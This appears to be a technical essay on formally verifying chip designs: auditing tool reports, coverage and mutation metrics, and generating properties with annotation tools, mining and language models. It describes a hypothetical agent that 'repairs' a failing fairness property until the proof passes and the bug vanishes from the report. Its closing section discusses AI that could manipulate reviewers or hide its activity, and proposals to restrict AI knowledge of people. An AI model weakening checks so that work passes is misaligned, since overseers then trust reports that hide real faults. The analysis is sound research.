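The verified designs were larger and slower than those of human engineers. The 8-bit multiplier had 37% more area and 85% more delay, and a 16-bit multiplier had 21% more area and 42% more delay. Engineers or an AI could then optimise the verified RTL and use it as the reference for later equivalence checks.

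Someone still has to write or adapt the C reference. Li and colleagues adapted an existing open-source library for the 16-bit operations, but wrote the C programs and the specification by hand for the 8-bit format, which Huawei's Ascend AI chips use.

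## Judging what a clean report shows

If a team runs all the apps on a block and every generated property passes, the design may obey every rule, table and reference that the apps used. But some checks may have stopped early, never applied, or run under assumptions that exclude real behaviour. An engineer can audit the report to find out whether any did.

### Auditing the report

The audit begins with the inconclusive results. A summary that counts only failures looks clean when a proof runs out of time, as happened with the faulty audio block at Broadcom. The numbers of proved, failed and inconclusive properties should therefore add up to the number generated, and the report should state how many cycles the engine checked for each inconclusive result.

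That depth means little until the engineer knows how many cycles the design needs to do anything interesting. Ranjan, Weber and Hanna, in *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification and Speeding Verification Closure*, compare it with the coverage targets in the logic that could affect the property. In their example, the engine has checked an assertion for 137 cycles, and that logic contains 1,200 targets:

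| Coverage targets | Number |
|---|---|
| Reached within 137 cycles | 865 |
| Reached only after 137 cycles | 230 |
| Proved unreachable | 55 |
| Inconclusive | 50 |

Excluding the unreachable targets, the check covers 865 / (1,200 − 55), or 76%. The engine has not tested the assertion in the other 230 situations that it has shown can occur. The deepest of these takes 191 cycles to reach, so a search to that depth would include them all. In a real circuit that keeps several caches consistent, assertions checked for 8 cycles each missed nearly 600 reachable targets. Those checked for 14 cycles missed fewer than ten, so Ranjan and colleagues suggest a depth of at least 14 for the rest.

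The next step is to look for vacuous proofs. If a property has the form "when A happens, B must follow", the engine can check whether A can ever happen. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes a system that runs this check in Jasper for every assertion. It would have exposed OpenTitan's unreachable register assertions. The check doesn't help with properties that have no condition, such as those for direct connections, which need toggle checks instead.

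Assumptions take longer to review. Ranjan and colleagues used 506 assumptions on the cache circuit. They compared which targets were unreachable with and without them, which left 77 targets to explain. Most had a known cause. For one that did not, the tool narrowed the 506 assumptions to the three responsible, which together forced two parts of a transaction to always arrive in the same order. The real circuit allowed either order, so every assertion that had passed until then had passed for only one of them.

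The report should also list the black boxes, since the engine doesn't check anything inside them. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), a study of security bugs in processors, warns that a badly chosen black box can hide a vulnerability when the tool traces where secret data can go. One likely reason is that the data's path runs through the box.

For waivers, the engineer can rerun the checks with all waivers off and see whether the written reasons still explain the failures.

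The last step is to confirm that the app applied each template everywhere it should have. If the generator produced no property for a register, that register doesn't appear in the report. A script can find such gaps by counting the registers in the map, the rows in the connection table and the array reads in the RTL, then comparing these totals with the numbers of generated properties. For OpenTitan's UART, this would have shown 13 registers and only four register assertions. The engineer should also check which rules were turned off, since both overflow rules were turned off in the Cypress run.

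### An arbiter that passes every check

A report can survive this audit even though the design doesn't do its job. An arbiter decides which of several blocks may use a shared resource, such as a memory. The one below has four ports and should let them take turns, but it always favours the lowest-numbered port:

```systemverilog
// Control register: bit i lets port i take part
always_ff @(posedge clk)
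  if (rst)     enable <= 4'b1111;
  else if (wr) enable <= wdata;

assign active = req & enable;
assign any    = (active != 0);

always_comb                       // winner has 2 bits
  if      (active[0]) winner = 0;
  else if (active[1]) winner = 1;
  else if (active[2]) winner = 2;
  else                winner = 3;

assign gnt      = any ? (4'b0001 << winner) : 4'b0000;
assign data_out = data_in[winner];    // data_in has 4 entries
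```

Each block asks for the memory by raising its bit of `req`, and the arbiter raises one bit of `gnt` in reply. If port 0 asks in every cycle, the other three ports wait forever. The apps report no problem:

| App | What it checks | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules | `winner < 4` | A 2-bit number can't exceed 3 |
| Unknown values | `gnt` and `data_out` don't depend on any X | The only register has a reset, and the inputs are known |
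| Registers | `enable` starts at 15 and stores what software writes | The RTL matches the register map |
| Connections | Each `req` and `gnt` bit joins the right block | The wires outside the arbiter are correct |
| Unreachable code | Every branch can run | Port 3 wins when no other port is asking |

Simulation coverage can also reach 100%, because tests in which only one port requests access at a time can run every branch. Equivalence checking would find the fault only if the team had an older arbiter that granted the ports access in turn.

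This property does fail:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
         active[3] |-> ##[0:3] (gnt[3] || !active[3]));
```

The property requires that when port 3 makes a request, the arbiter grants it or the port withdraws it in that cycle or one of the next three. An arbiter that grants ports in turn satisfies this, since port 3 waits for at most three others. Here the engine finds a four-cycle counterexample in which ports 0 and 3 both keep requesting and the arbiter grants port 0 every time.

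An app can't derive the fairness property from the RTL, because many arbiters favour one port on purpose. If port 0 belongs to a circuit that must refresh the memory before it loses data, the same RTL could be correct and the fairness property would be wrong. The fairness requirement comes from a sentence in the specification, such as "the four ports take turns", or from the architect who knows what the four blocks need. The limit of three further cycles follows from that requirement, the number of ports and the arbiter's rate of one port per cycle.

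The audit can miss an overly restrictive assumption. Suppose an engineer has assumed that only one of the arbiter's ports makes a request at a time. Every branch is still reachable, so the list of unreachable targets is the same with and without the assumption. But port 3 then never competes with another port, so even the fairness property passes.

### Measuring how much the properties check

Formal tools offer three measures of how thoroughly a set of properties checks a design. Cadence's *Jasper COV App* provides all of them.

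The simplest is the cone of influence, which is all the logic that could affect a property. The tool finds it by tracing wires backwards from the signals in the property. Logic outside every cone is certainly unchecked. In the cache circuit, 4,655 of the 38,633 coverage targets (12%) were outside the cones of all 362 assertions. Almost 10,000 were in the cones of five or fewer assertions, and nearly all of these involved data passing through the circuit.

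A property's cone can include logic that the proof doesn't use, so being in the cone is only weak evidence that the logic has been checked. The cone of `winner < 4` contains the whole chain of `if` statements, the requests and the control register, but the property holds simply because `winner` has two bits.

The proof core is the part of the cone that is enough to prove the property. For `winner < 4`, it contains none of the arbiter's decision logic. Eslinger and colleagues give a similar example in which a state machine must never raise two outputs at once. The engine proved this from a few output assignments, without using the machine's state. The proof core is a much stricter measure than the cone, but the tool can compute it only for completed proofs, and on some designs this takes a lot of computation.

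Mutation measures whether the properties would notice a mistake. The tool inserts small faults, one at a time, into its own model of the design and checks whether any property fails. The score is:

mutation score = *D* / (*N* − *E*)

Here *N* is the number of faults inserted, *E* is the number that don't change the design's behaviour, and *D* is the number the properties detect. For the arbiter, the generated checks could give the following results on ten faults. A signal change that becomes unreachable counts as a detection.

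| Fault inserted | Result |
|---|---|
| `enable` starts at 7 | Detected by the reset check |
| `enable` stores the inverse of `wdata` | Detected by the write check |
| `enable` loads when `wr` is 0 | Detected by the write check |
| Port 2's branch selects port 3 | Detected: `gnt[2]` can never rise |
| `active` is `req \| enable` | Missed |
| `active` ignores `enable` | Missed |
| Port 0 wins when nobody asks | Missed |
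| `data_out` always comes from port 0 | Missed |
| Port 1 takes priority over port 0 | Missed |
| `active != 0` becomes `active > 0` | No change in behaviour |

The score is 4 / (10 − 1), or 44%, even though the cone of influence of the check on unknown values includes the whole arbiter.

An engineer can raise the score by adding properties. One could require that only an enabled port that is asking can win:

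```systemverilog
(gnt & ~(req & enable)) == 0
```

This detects three of the missed faults and raises the score to 7/9, or 78%. Another property, that the data comes from the winning port, raises it to 8/9. Only the fault that changes the order of the ports is left, and the engineer could deal with it by copying the order from the RTL:

```systemverilog
active[0] |-> gnt[0]      // port 0 always wins
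```

The engine proves this, and the score is now 100%. The arbiter is still unfair, and one of the properties now requires it to be. If the engineer had looked up the correct order in the specification instead, they would have found the bug by following up the last missed fault.

Eslinger and colleagues use mutation in this second way. Their state machine could stay in one state too long, and mutation showed which part of the design had a missing requirement. Somebody then had to add the requirement to the test plan and write an assertion for it.

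The score also depends on the kinds of fault the tool inserts. Ranjan and colleagues suggest disconnecting each register from the logic that drives it. An arbiter that grants requests in turn needs a register to store the last winner, but this one has no such register for the tool to disconnect.

### Experiments on designs with known bugs

Running the vendors' apps on designs with known bugs would best show how many bugs the generated properties catch. The published experiments here used hand-written properties or research generators instead, so they are only a rough guide.

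*When a Patch is Not Enough* tested Jasper on 31 bugs that the researchers had inserted into an open-source chip, many of them modelled on published hardware flaws. Although the researchers knew where each bug was and wrote properties to match, they detected only 15 of the 31 (48%). Some bugs involved too many modules for the engine, while others depended on timing, cache contents or firmware behaviour. One bug let an untrusted serial block reach the addresses of the chip's control block. No general coding rule forbids this, so to catch it, an app would need information about which blocks are trusted.

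*Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (2024) repeated the experiment with the same tool and the same design. The new properties found some bugs that the first team had missed, but missed others that it had found. Since little else had changed, the difference probably came from the choice of properties. One new assertion targets a bug that hangs the processor's decoder. It requires a state machine to leave its `DECODE` state, which is close to the apps' general rule on stuck states, so an app might have found that bug without any knowledge of the processor.

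A page-table walker, the part of a processor that looks up where a program's data is in memory, is a real counterpart to the arbiter. *AutoSVA* (2021) describes a program that generates properties from short notes about a module's requests and responses. It turned 110 lines of notes on several modules into 236 properties, mainly about whether each request makes progress. The properties exposed known bugs in two other modules, one within a second, and the engine proved every property of the page-table walker. But *Using LLMs to Facilitate Formal Verification of RTL* (2023) later found in the project's records that the page-table walker had contained a bug these properties missed. A different set of assertions, written with the language model GPT-4, exposed it.

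Results improve when a generator has a better source of intent. *CHARGE* (2026) uses a public catalogue of common weaknesses to generate security assertions, and detected 27 of 42 known bugs (64%) in designs from a hardware hacking competition. It failed to produce a meaningful description of the correct behaviour for 13 of the 42, so most of the 15 misses occurred because the generator couldn't identify what to check, not because it wrote the assertion badly or the engine failed.

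These percentages refer to bugs that researchers had selected, many of them inserted on purpose. *A Formal Verification Methodology for Checking Data Integrity* (2007) describes a real project in which engineers wrote 2,047 properties of a few narrow kinds, mostly about whether the design detects corrupted data. Checking these properties revealed seven logic bugs, about 5% of the project's total. The study is old and the properties were not from an app, but it shows that even a large number of narrow properties may find only a small share of the bugs.

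### What the industry surveys show

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group survey chip projects every two years. The latest survey, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), found that 5% of projects had working chips on the first attempt, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts the figure at 30% to 33% from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when it was 26%.

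The fall since 2024 is the most reliable part of this trend, because the survey's recruitment method changed that year. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the new sample had 604 people, 320 of them working on chips and the rest on FPGAs, which users can reprogram. It was particularly rich in makers of processors and AI accelerators, whose designs are among the hardest to verify. A second attempt is also sometimes planned. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four.

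Logic and functional errors are still a major reason for extra attempts. They ranked first in the 2022 survey, ahead of analog problems, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. The 2026 respondents also reported problems with firmware, safety and security. The logic and functional category is too broad to show what the apps could have prevented, since it includes both an array index that runs out of range and an arbiter that doesn't take turns. Schirrmeister links many of the design errors to changed or misunderstood specifications, which a check based only on the RTL can't detect.

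The apps are now common. The survey's category of automatic formal tools includes connectivity, deadlock, X and reachability checks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification In Crisis*, a sponsored article based on the 2022 survey, says that more than a third of chip projects used formal property checking and slightly fewer used automatic tools. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, citing the 2024 survey, reports that use of automatic tools was growing by about 8.7% a year and use of property checking by 5.8%.

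First-attempt success fell while the use of apps rose, but this doesn't show that the apps don't work. Designs also became more complex, and the survey doesn't compare similar projects with and without apps. Siemens itself warns against attributing the fall to any single cause.

### The case for the apps

Supporters can reply that the apps aren't meant to show that a chip does its job. Hardee says that Superlint looks for problems that "might not be functionally wrong" but break the rules for a successful implementation, and that teams should find these before verification begins. In Siemens' *Verification solutions that help reduce bug cost*, Harry Foster, who leads the company's survey, says that AutoCheck users don't need to be formal experts and can find problems that both lint and simulation miss. If designers can run these checks themselves, the experts have more time for properties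 such as fairness.

Haridas and colleagues offer some support for this from Intel, where designers ran Superlint on a new clock-management module and fixed the bugs it found. Some of those bugs led them to correct the feature's definition. The verification team then found no bugs in the delivered RTL. This is a good result for an early check, but Haridas and colleagues don't say how thoroughly the team had tested the module, and they have no similar module developed without Superlint for comparison.

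The argument depends on someone using the saved time to write the functional properties. Eslinger and colleagues recommend linking properties to requirements in the test plan, which would make a missing property easier to spot. For the arbiter, the plan would list "the four ports take turns" with no property beside it, however many generated checks had passed.

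## Getting further properties without a formal expert

The property that exposes the unfair arbiter is only two lines long, but many designers don't know SystemVerilog's timing operators well enough to write it. Programs can produce similar properties from short notes on a module's interface, from recorded simulation runs or from a written specification. The errors a program misses depend on which of these sources it treats as correct.

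### Notes on requests and responses

The program in *AutoSVA*, developed at Princeton, relies on a pattern common to many hardware modules: one block sends a request and another must respond. The designer adds comments to the module's list of inputs and outputs, naming the signals that make up each request and response. For port 3 of the arbiter, they could be:

```systemverilog
/*AUTOSVA
port3: p3_req -in> p3_res
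p3_req_val = req[3]
p3_req_ack = gnt[3]
p3_res_val = gnt[3]
*/
```

The arrow `-in>` means that the request comes into this module, which must answer it. The suffix `val` marks the cycles in which a request or response is present, and `ack` marks the cycle in which the module accepts the request. AutoSVA fills in a template for each suffix:

| Suffix | Generated property |
|---|---|
| `val` | Every request eventually gets a response, and every response follows a request |
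| `ack` | The receiver eventually accepts each request, unless the sender withdraws it |
| `stable` | The sender keeps a request unchanged until the receiver accepts it |
| `transid` | The response has the same identification number as the request |
| `transid_unique` | Only one request with a given number is open at a time |
| `data` | The response carries the same data as the request |

For port 3, the `ack` line leads to a property of this form:

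```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
         req[3] |-> s_eventually (!req[3] || gnt[3]));
```

The unfair arbiter violates the property because port 0 can keep requesting forever while port 3 waits. The designer has to add an assumption that software leaves port 3 enabled, since a disabled port also waits forever. The property is weaker than the hand-written one because it has no time limit, so an arbiter that made port 3 wait for a million cycles would pass.

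AutoSVA uses the direction of the arrow to determine each block's responsibilities. For an incoming request, it asserts that the module responds and assumes that the sender keeps the request stable. For an outgoing request, it assumes that a response arrives and asserts that the module keeps the request stable. It also writes supporting code, such as a counter of open requests, which the engine needs to detect unrequested responses.

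The Princeton team tried the program on seven modules from two open-source projects, the Ariane processor and the OpenPiton multi-core system, whose designs had already gone into working chips. Writing the notes for the first two modules took about 30 minutes. The first counterexample in Ariane's memory management unit was a false alarm that resembled the arbiter's fault. The unit always serves data address lookups before instruction address lookups, so an instruction lookup could wait forever. The team decided this could not happen in practice, because one instruction cannot cause that many data lookups, and added an assumption to exclude it.

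The next counterexample revealed a real bug. When a program requested data at a misaligned address, the unit correctly reported an error immediately, but it also started a lookup. If the lookup failed too, the unit sent a second response to the same request. The engine found the bug in less than a second, with a five-cycle trace, and proved the property after the team fixed the RTL.

The other new bug was in a buffer that connects a memory unit to OpenPiton's on-chip network. The buffer relied on the sender never having more open requests than the buffer had entries. This was true of the cache that originally used it but not of the new unit, so the design could deadlock. Most of the signal names already followed AutoSVA's conventions, so three lines of annotations were enough to find the fault. One of the known bugs that the properties exposed was in Ariane's load-store unit and had first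 been found during a long run on FPGA hardware.

AutoSVA takes as correct both the rule that requests get matching responses and the designer's description of which signals make up each request and response. Its properties don't specify what a response should contain, except for any data that should pass through unchanged. A multiplier that answered every request with the wrong product would still satisfy them.

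### Mining properties from simulation

A mining program works without notes by searching recorded signal values for patterns and writing them as properties. GoldMine, from 2010, combines this search with analysis of the RTL. HARM, a later open-source program, can work from the recordings alone. It fills in templates with conditions from the recordings, discards the resulting properties that the recordings contradict, looks for extra conditions that would make others hold, and ranks the results. Cadence's *Jasper BPS App* describes the commercial equivalent, Behavioral Property Synthesis, which also sorts its properties into high, medium and low value.

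Simulations of the unfair arbiter would show port 0 getting a grant every time it requests one. A miner could therefore produce `active[0] |-> gnt[0]`, the same property an engineer would get by copying the port order from the RTL. The engine proves this property, although the property requires the buggy behavior. Similarly, mining the state machine that loses data after an error could produce a property that requires the transition from `WAIT` to `IDLE`.

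A formal engine can remove a different kind of mistake, a pattern that holds only in the recorded runs. If no test has two ports requesting access at once, the miner could produce the property that `gnt` always equals `active`, and the engine would refute it. Such accidental patterns may be common. In *Spec2Assertion*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran GoldMine on four small designs. For one design of about 420 lines, it produced 906 assertions because it treats each bit of a bus separately, but only 37 were distinct. Across all four designs, 96 assertions were distinct, and Jasper proved 20 of them. Some of the other 76 may be true but need assumptions about the inputs.

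More simulation doesn't always produce more assertions. In *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (Yan, Zheng and Zhang, 2026), increasing the number of random tests on one benchmark from 150 to 6,000 left the number of mined assertions at 35, because the tests reached only about 28% of the branches. Yan and colleagues used a formal engine to reach more branches before mining, then had GPT-5 propose assertions for behaviour that was still unchecked. This roughly doubled the number of assertions across seven designs. But their method keeps an assertion only if the design satisfies it, so a better search also turns more of the design's bugs into assertions.

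Mined properties can still lead someone to a bug. Cadence points out that an unexpected property may mean the RTL doesn't match its specification. An architect who reads "port 0 always wins" might recognize the mistake immediately. Engineers can also check the properties after the block is integrated into a larger chip, where a failure shows that the surrounding logic is using the block in a new way.

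Recorded bugs are less of a problem when the recordings come from a design that people already trust. *RTLuminate* (Ardakani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to help small language models write RTL. Companies can run these models on their own computers, without sending confidential designs to an outside service. HARM mines assertions from simulations of a reference design. When the model's RTL violates them, the same model summarizes the failures in words and tries again.

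One task was a circuit whose output should be 1 when any of its three inputs is 1. The model's first attempt gave 0 when only `b` was 1. HARM had mined the rule that the output is 1 whenever `b` is 1, along with similar rules for the other inputs. Given a summary of the failures, the model wrote the correct version, `a | b | c`.

Ardakani and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback with a model of 3 billion parameters on 156 small design problems. The model made five separate attempts at each problem and could revise each one up to five times:

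| Feedback to the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No revisions | 25.6% |
| Only that the attempt was wrong | 39.1% |
| The simulator's error messages | 44.9% |
| Failures of the mined assertions | 43.6% |
| The model's own summary of those failures | 51.9% |

About half of the total gain came from letting the model try again. The raw assertion failures helped no more than ordinary simulation messages. Summaries of the failures helped more, but Ardakani and colleagues didn't test summaries of the simulator's messages, so the benefit may come from the summarizing rather than the mined assertions. A team that has the RTL of a trusted reference could also use equivalence checking, which compares all behaviour at the outputs instead of the patterns in a few recordings.

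### Translating a specification with language models

A language model can generate properties from the document that requires the ports to take turns, before any RTL exists. These properties can't copy errors from the RTL, but they can contain errors from the document or from its translation into properties.

Wu, Pan and colleagues split the translation into steps. GPT-4o first extracts the sentences that describe how signals behave, then replaces descriptions of signals with their names, rewrites each sentence as a condition and a result, and turns these into SystemVerilog. One sentence may contain several rules. For example, a sentence in the specification of a crossbar, which connects several senders to several receivers, states that the first request wins and that priority decides between simultaneous requests. The method separates these rules so that each gets its own property.

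The four test designs were functionally correct and had 400 to 1,200 lines of RTL. The model wrote 479 assertions, of which 446 compiled and Jasper proved 118. Some of the rest may be wrong. Wu, Pan and colleagues argue that others may be unproven because the specification left out conditions on the inputs, so the engine tried situations that never occur. An engineer would then have to supply the missing assumptions.

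*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 83 open-source designs, which average 2,888 lines and include processors, memory controllers and encryption circuits. Six models wrote assertions from the specifications alone. Jasper then checked the assertions on a correct version of each design and on 20 versions with one inserted bug each.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at catching bugs, wrote about 38 valid assertions per design. Jasper proved about 21 of them on the correct RTL, and those caught 11.7% of the bugs. Jasper proved a larger share of GPT-5.2's assertions, 22 of 30, but they caught only 10.2%. With three runs of each model combined, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 18.5%. Newer models have since surpassed all of these and may do better at this task.

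Most of the proved assertions were too weak to detect a bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proved assertions had cones of influence covering 66% of the logic, but their proofs depended on only 23% of it.

The results also depend on the quality of the specification. *AssertLLM2* used a language model to reorganize each specification, remove irrelevant text and describe the figures in words. Human experts then compared the result with the original, clause by clause. For a unit that computes trigonometric functions, the assertions' cones of influence covered 37% of the logic with the original specification and 76% with the edited one. The experiment therefore didn't need anyone to write properties, but it still needed people who could review a specification.

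*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026), a review of the field, recommends giving specifications a uniform structure and the same signal names as the RTL. Designers can do both without learning a property language.

A model can also fill gaps in a specification. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (Tan, Meng and Lyu, 2026) describes a divider whose specification gave the steps of the calculation but never stated that the remainder must be smaller than the divisor. The generated properties included this rule. The system translates such properties back into English, adds them to the specification, and then runs a model again to write the RTL.

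Ten attempts at each of five design tasks, using the original specification, produced between four and nine different behaviours per task. Adding the rules reduced this to between one and three, and more of the designs passed the benchmark's own tests. Division has a standard definition, so the model could supply the missing rule from general knowledge. But it can't use general knowledge to determine whether an arbiter should serve its ports in turn or favour the port that refreshes the memory. If the specification omits this, the model has to guess, and the properties may then match the RTL even though both are wrong.

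### When the model also sees the RTL

Showing the RTL to the model lets it look up exact signal names, find which clock a register uses and see how many cycles an operation takes. But the model may then write properties that describe what the design does instead of what it should do.

*From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) describes ProofLoop, an agent that receives the RTL and a plain-language description of what to check. It writes assertions, runs Jasper and revises them using any error messages or counterexamples, for up to three rounds. On 192 small designs, Qwen3.5-35B produced assertions that compiled 93.7% of the time. Mashnoor and colleagues report 82.0% "functional correctness", up from 43.2% without the tools.

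This figure is the share of assertions that Jasper proved on the same RTL that the model had read. It is a reasonable measure if the RTL is correct, as the benchmark assumes. On the unfair arbiter, it would reward the wrong result. The agent might begin with the right fairness property, and Jasper would return a counterexample in which port 0 keeps winning. The agent could then "repair" the property like this:

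```systemverilog
active[3] && active[2:0] == 0 |-> gnt[3]
```

Under the property, port 3 is now guaranteed a grant only when no other port is requesting one. Jasper proves the property, the score goes up, and the bug no longer appears in the report.

*AssertLLM2* directly tested the effect of faulty RTL by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification and RTL containing five bugs, and asking it to write assertions that would expose them. On two of the smaller designs, a cipher and a signal-processing circuit, its assertions caught more of the bugs than those it wrote after seeing correct RTL, apparently because the contradictions with the specification were easy to spot. It did much worse on a processor and a coprocessor, and Wu, Fang and colleagues suggest that the faulty code misled it.

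*Verify the Verifier* separates the two sources more carefully. Its system looks for bugs that a design's existing simulation tests have missed. The tests for OpenTitan's pulse-width controller, for example, skip any pulse whose period differs from the expected one, so they never report a wrong period. Claude Opus 5.5 first compares recorded signals with the documentation, without seeing the RTL, and lists apparent contradictions. It then writes assertions for these, for which it must take the required behaviour from the documentation and may use an excerpt of the RTL only for signal names and conditions.

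The Texas A&M researchers inserted 564 bugs into four OpenTitan blocks, and 241 of the faulty versions passed every test. Removing duplicates, harmless changes, bugs that the tests never triggered and some others left 68 bugs to find. The system caught 41. Given only the documentation and signal names, the same model caught 11, although it wrote one set of assertions per design instead of one per bug. The recordings showed the system which behaviour had gone wrong. It was less good at noticing when something failed to happen, such as an alert that a faulty random-number generator should have raised.

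The results of these studies aren't directly comparable, because the designs and the inserted bugs differ. "Trusted RTL" below means the version that the researchers took as correct:

| Study and model | What the model sees | Assertions that compile | Proved on trusted RTL | Inserted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spec2Assertion*, GPT-4o | Specification | 93% | 26% | Not measured |
| *AssertLLM2*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Specification | 93% | 55% | 12% |
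| *AssertLLM2*, GPT-5.2 | Specification | 95% | 73% | 10% |
| *Verify the Verifier*, Claude Opus 5.5 | Specification, recorded signals, RTL excerpt | Not given | 43–49% | 60% |
| ProofLoop, Qwen3.5-35B | RTL, description of what to check | 94% | 82% | Not measured |

Of these measures, proof on trusted RTL comes closest to showing that an assertion matches the designer's intent, but a trivial assertion also passes. The proof percentages are shares of the assertions that compiled, except for ProofLoop, which also includes those that didn't compile in the total.

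These methods can also be hard to reproduce. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026), researchers tried published assertion generators on OpenTitan modules. They found no pattern to which assertions passed and which failed, and used hand-written ones instead.

### AI agents from the vendors

All three vendors released AI agents for verification in 2026. The most specific result from a user is for Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent, which writes designs, test plans and tests, and runs Cadence's tools. In Cadence's February 2026 announcement, Daniel Cummings of the chip company Tenstorrent says the agent cut formal verification time by up to a factor of four in a three-month evaluation on three important blocks. An Altera manager says it cut verification effort by about a factor of ten "in some areas". At the Computex trade show later that year, Cadence announced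 a more autonomous version that runs both simulation and Jasper. Cadence forecast that the agents would shorten a five-week verification loop at Nvidia to less than a day.

Siemens (2026) launched the Questa One Agentic Toolkit the same February. Its first agents write RTL, run lint, check clock-domain crossings, plan verification and debug failures. They can also use the formal tools in Questa One SFV. Engineers can call the toolkit from general coding agents such as Claude Code. A MediaTek manager says engineers with little experience of the tool became proficient within hours and finished tasks that usually take days. The start-up Tsavorite says it has adopted agents for formal property verification. Siemens also sells Property Assist. According to SemiWiki's *The Siemens Questa plus AI Story Gathers Momentum*, it writes assertions from requests in ordinary language.

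Synopsys' equivalent is Formal Advisor. *AI Meets Formal Practical Applications from Industry Leaders* (Prajapati, Jain and Momin, 2026) describes it as generating properties and other parts of a formal test set-up. Synopsys reports that one unnamed customer's engineers became 35% more productive in formal work with its generative tools. In March 2026, Synopsys introduced a group of agents that write RTL, run lint and generate tests for individual blocks, and claimed that customers were twice as productive. In July, Synopsys and Nvidia demonstrated an agent that plans the whole verification process and directs other agents until the tests reach their coverage goals.

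The users describe how much time they saved, but they don't report how many of the generated properties were wrong or how many bugs the agents missed. Nvidia gives a more informative figure for its own AI agent, reporting that about half of its helper assertions were usable. But a wrong helper assertion does little damage, because the engine has to prove it before relying on it. This check doesn't protect against a property that misstates what the architect wants.

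### Reading properties instead of writing them

A person still has to decide whether each generated property expresses the right requirement. When a property fails, the fault may lie in the RTL, the specification or the property. Tan and colleagues use a language model to decide which is at fault. *Verify the Verifier* ran 167 assertions on the original design, which served as a reference, and found that 86 were wrong. A real project has no such reference, so an engineer would have to examine each failure.

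Many of the 86 accurately translated documents that the RTL didn't follow. OpenTitan's documentation says that disabling a channel of its pattern generator resets the channel, but in the RTL, a channel that software disables partway through a pattern stays active. This contradiction accounted for all 31 wrong assertions on that block. The researchers counted the assertions as wrong because they treated the RTL as correct, but only someone who knows what the block is for can say whether to change the RTL or the documentation.

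Reading a property does take less skill in the language than writing one. A reader needn't remember the syntax or write the supporting code, and a program can translate the property into English. The timing is harder. Shih, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FLAG*, give the example of a common rule for buses: data must remain stable while `VALID` is 1 and `READY` is 0. Language models have translated such rules in the first of these two ways, but the second is correct:

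```systemverilog
VALID && !READY |-> $stable(DATA)        // wrong
VALID && !READY |-> ##1 $stable(DATA)    // right
```

Because `$stable` compares a signal with its value one cycle earlier, the first property forbids the sender from changing the data in the cycle when it raises `VALID`, which is when new data should appear. The second requires the data to stay the same in the next cycle. An English translation of the first, incorrect property, "when `VALID` is 1 and `READY` is 0, `DATA` is stable", sounds just like the original rule.

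A short example makes the difference visible:

| Signal | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `VALID` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `READY` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `DATA` | 5 | 9 | 9 |

This is a normal transfer of the value 9. The right property accepts it, but the wrong one rejects it in cycle 2 because the data has just changed from 5 to 9. A designer who knows the bus can see that the transfer is legal without knowing what `$stable` means. Shih and colleagues automate this test by generating many candidate properties from templates and discarding any that conflict with the timing diagrams in the bus specification. A language model then compares English versions of the remaining properties with the specification's text. They did it this way because models were better at judging a list of properties than at finding the right ones in a long document.

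People might need much less expertise in property languages if they could classify examples of behaviour as allowed or forbidden. A tool could show the arbiter's architect a trace in which port 3 waits while port 0 wins four times in a row, and ask whether this is acceptable. The architect would need to know the four blocks to answer, but not SystemVerilog. None of these studies measured how often designers without formal training judge such examples correctly.

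Reviewing a list of properties also can't reveal a requirement that none of them covers. Linking the properties to a test plan exposes the gap only if the plan includes that requirement. If the requirement that the ports take turns is in neither the plan nor the specification, the architect has to remember it.

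## Setting tasks for a restricted AI with these checks

An architect who knows what a chip is for can supply a requirement that is missing from the specification. An AI that knows very little about people and their purposes could not do this, so it would have to rely entirely on its written instructions and the checks on its work. Some researchers want to build such an AI, and formal apps could set some of its tasks.

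### Why some researchers want to keep an AI from information about people

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the main arguments. In its example, a very capable AI designs a city's transit system. People run the AI on invented data and judge whether its designs look good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, some of its designs may only look good, and the reviewers may not notice. If it knows about transport but not about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them is more likely to be good. Kumar and Garrabrant call this second kind of review an independent audit. They compare the first kind to an exam for which a student has studied past papers instead of the subject.

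Their other main argument is that an AI's knowledge of human psychology and values can make mistakes in building it more harmful. An AI with a wrong goal can hide its activity or manipulate people more easily if it has a good model of human psychology. If a programmer reverses a plus or minus sign in the objective, an AI meant to satisfy human preferences would work against them, while an AI meant to solve puzzles would do something unrelated to people. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider these arguments decisive.

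*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a proposal of this kind called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about the world outside those problems.

A restricted AI still needs instructions, but a request in English contains information about people, and often only a reader who knows about people can interpret it. For example, "Make the buttons respond quickly" depends on how long a person is willing to wait. A formal specification avoids this problem because a program can check the result without knowing why anyone wants it.

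*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a general framework for using formal specifications in AI safety, with three parts: a world model of the AI's surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that world model. In chip design, the RTL's behaviour and the assumptions about its inputs could serve as the world model, the properties as the specification, and the formal engine as the verifier. The world model should cover every relevant effect, if necessary by allowing more than can really happen. A formal engine does this when it lets an input or the output of a black box take any value, but an assumption that is too strict excludes behaviour that can really happen.

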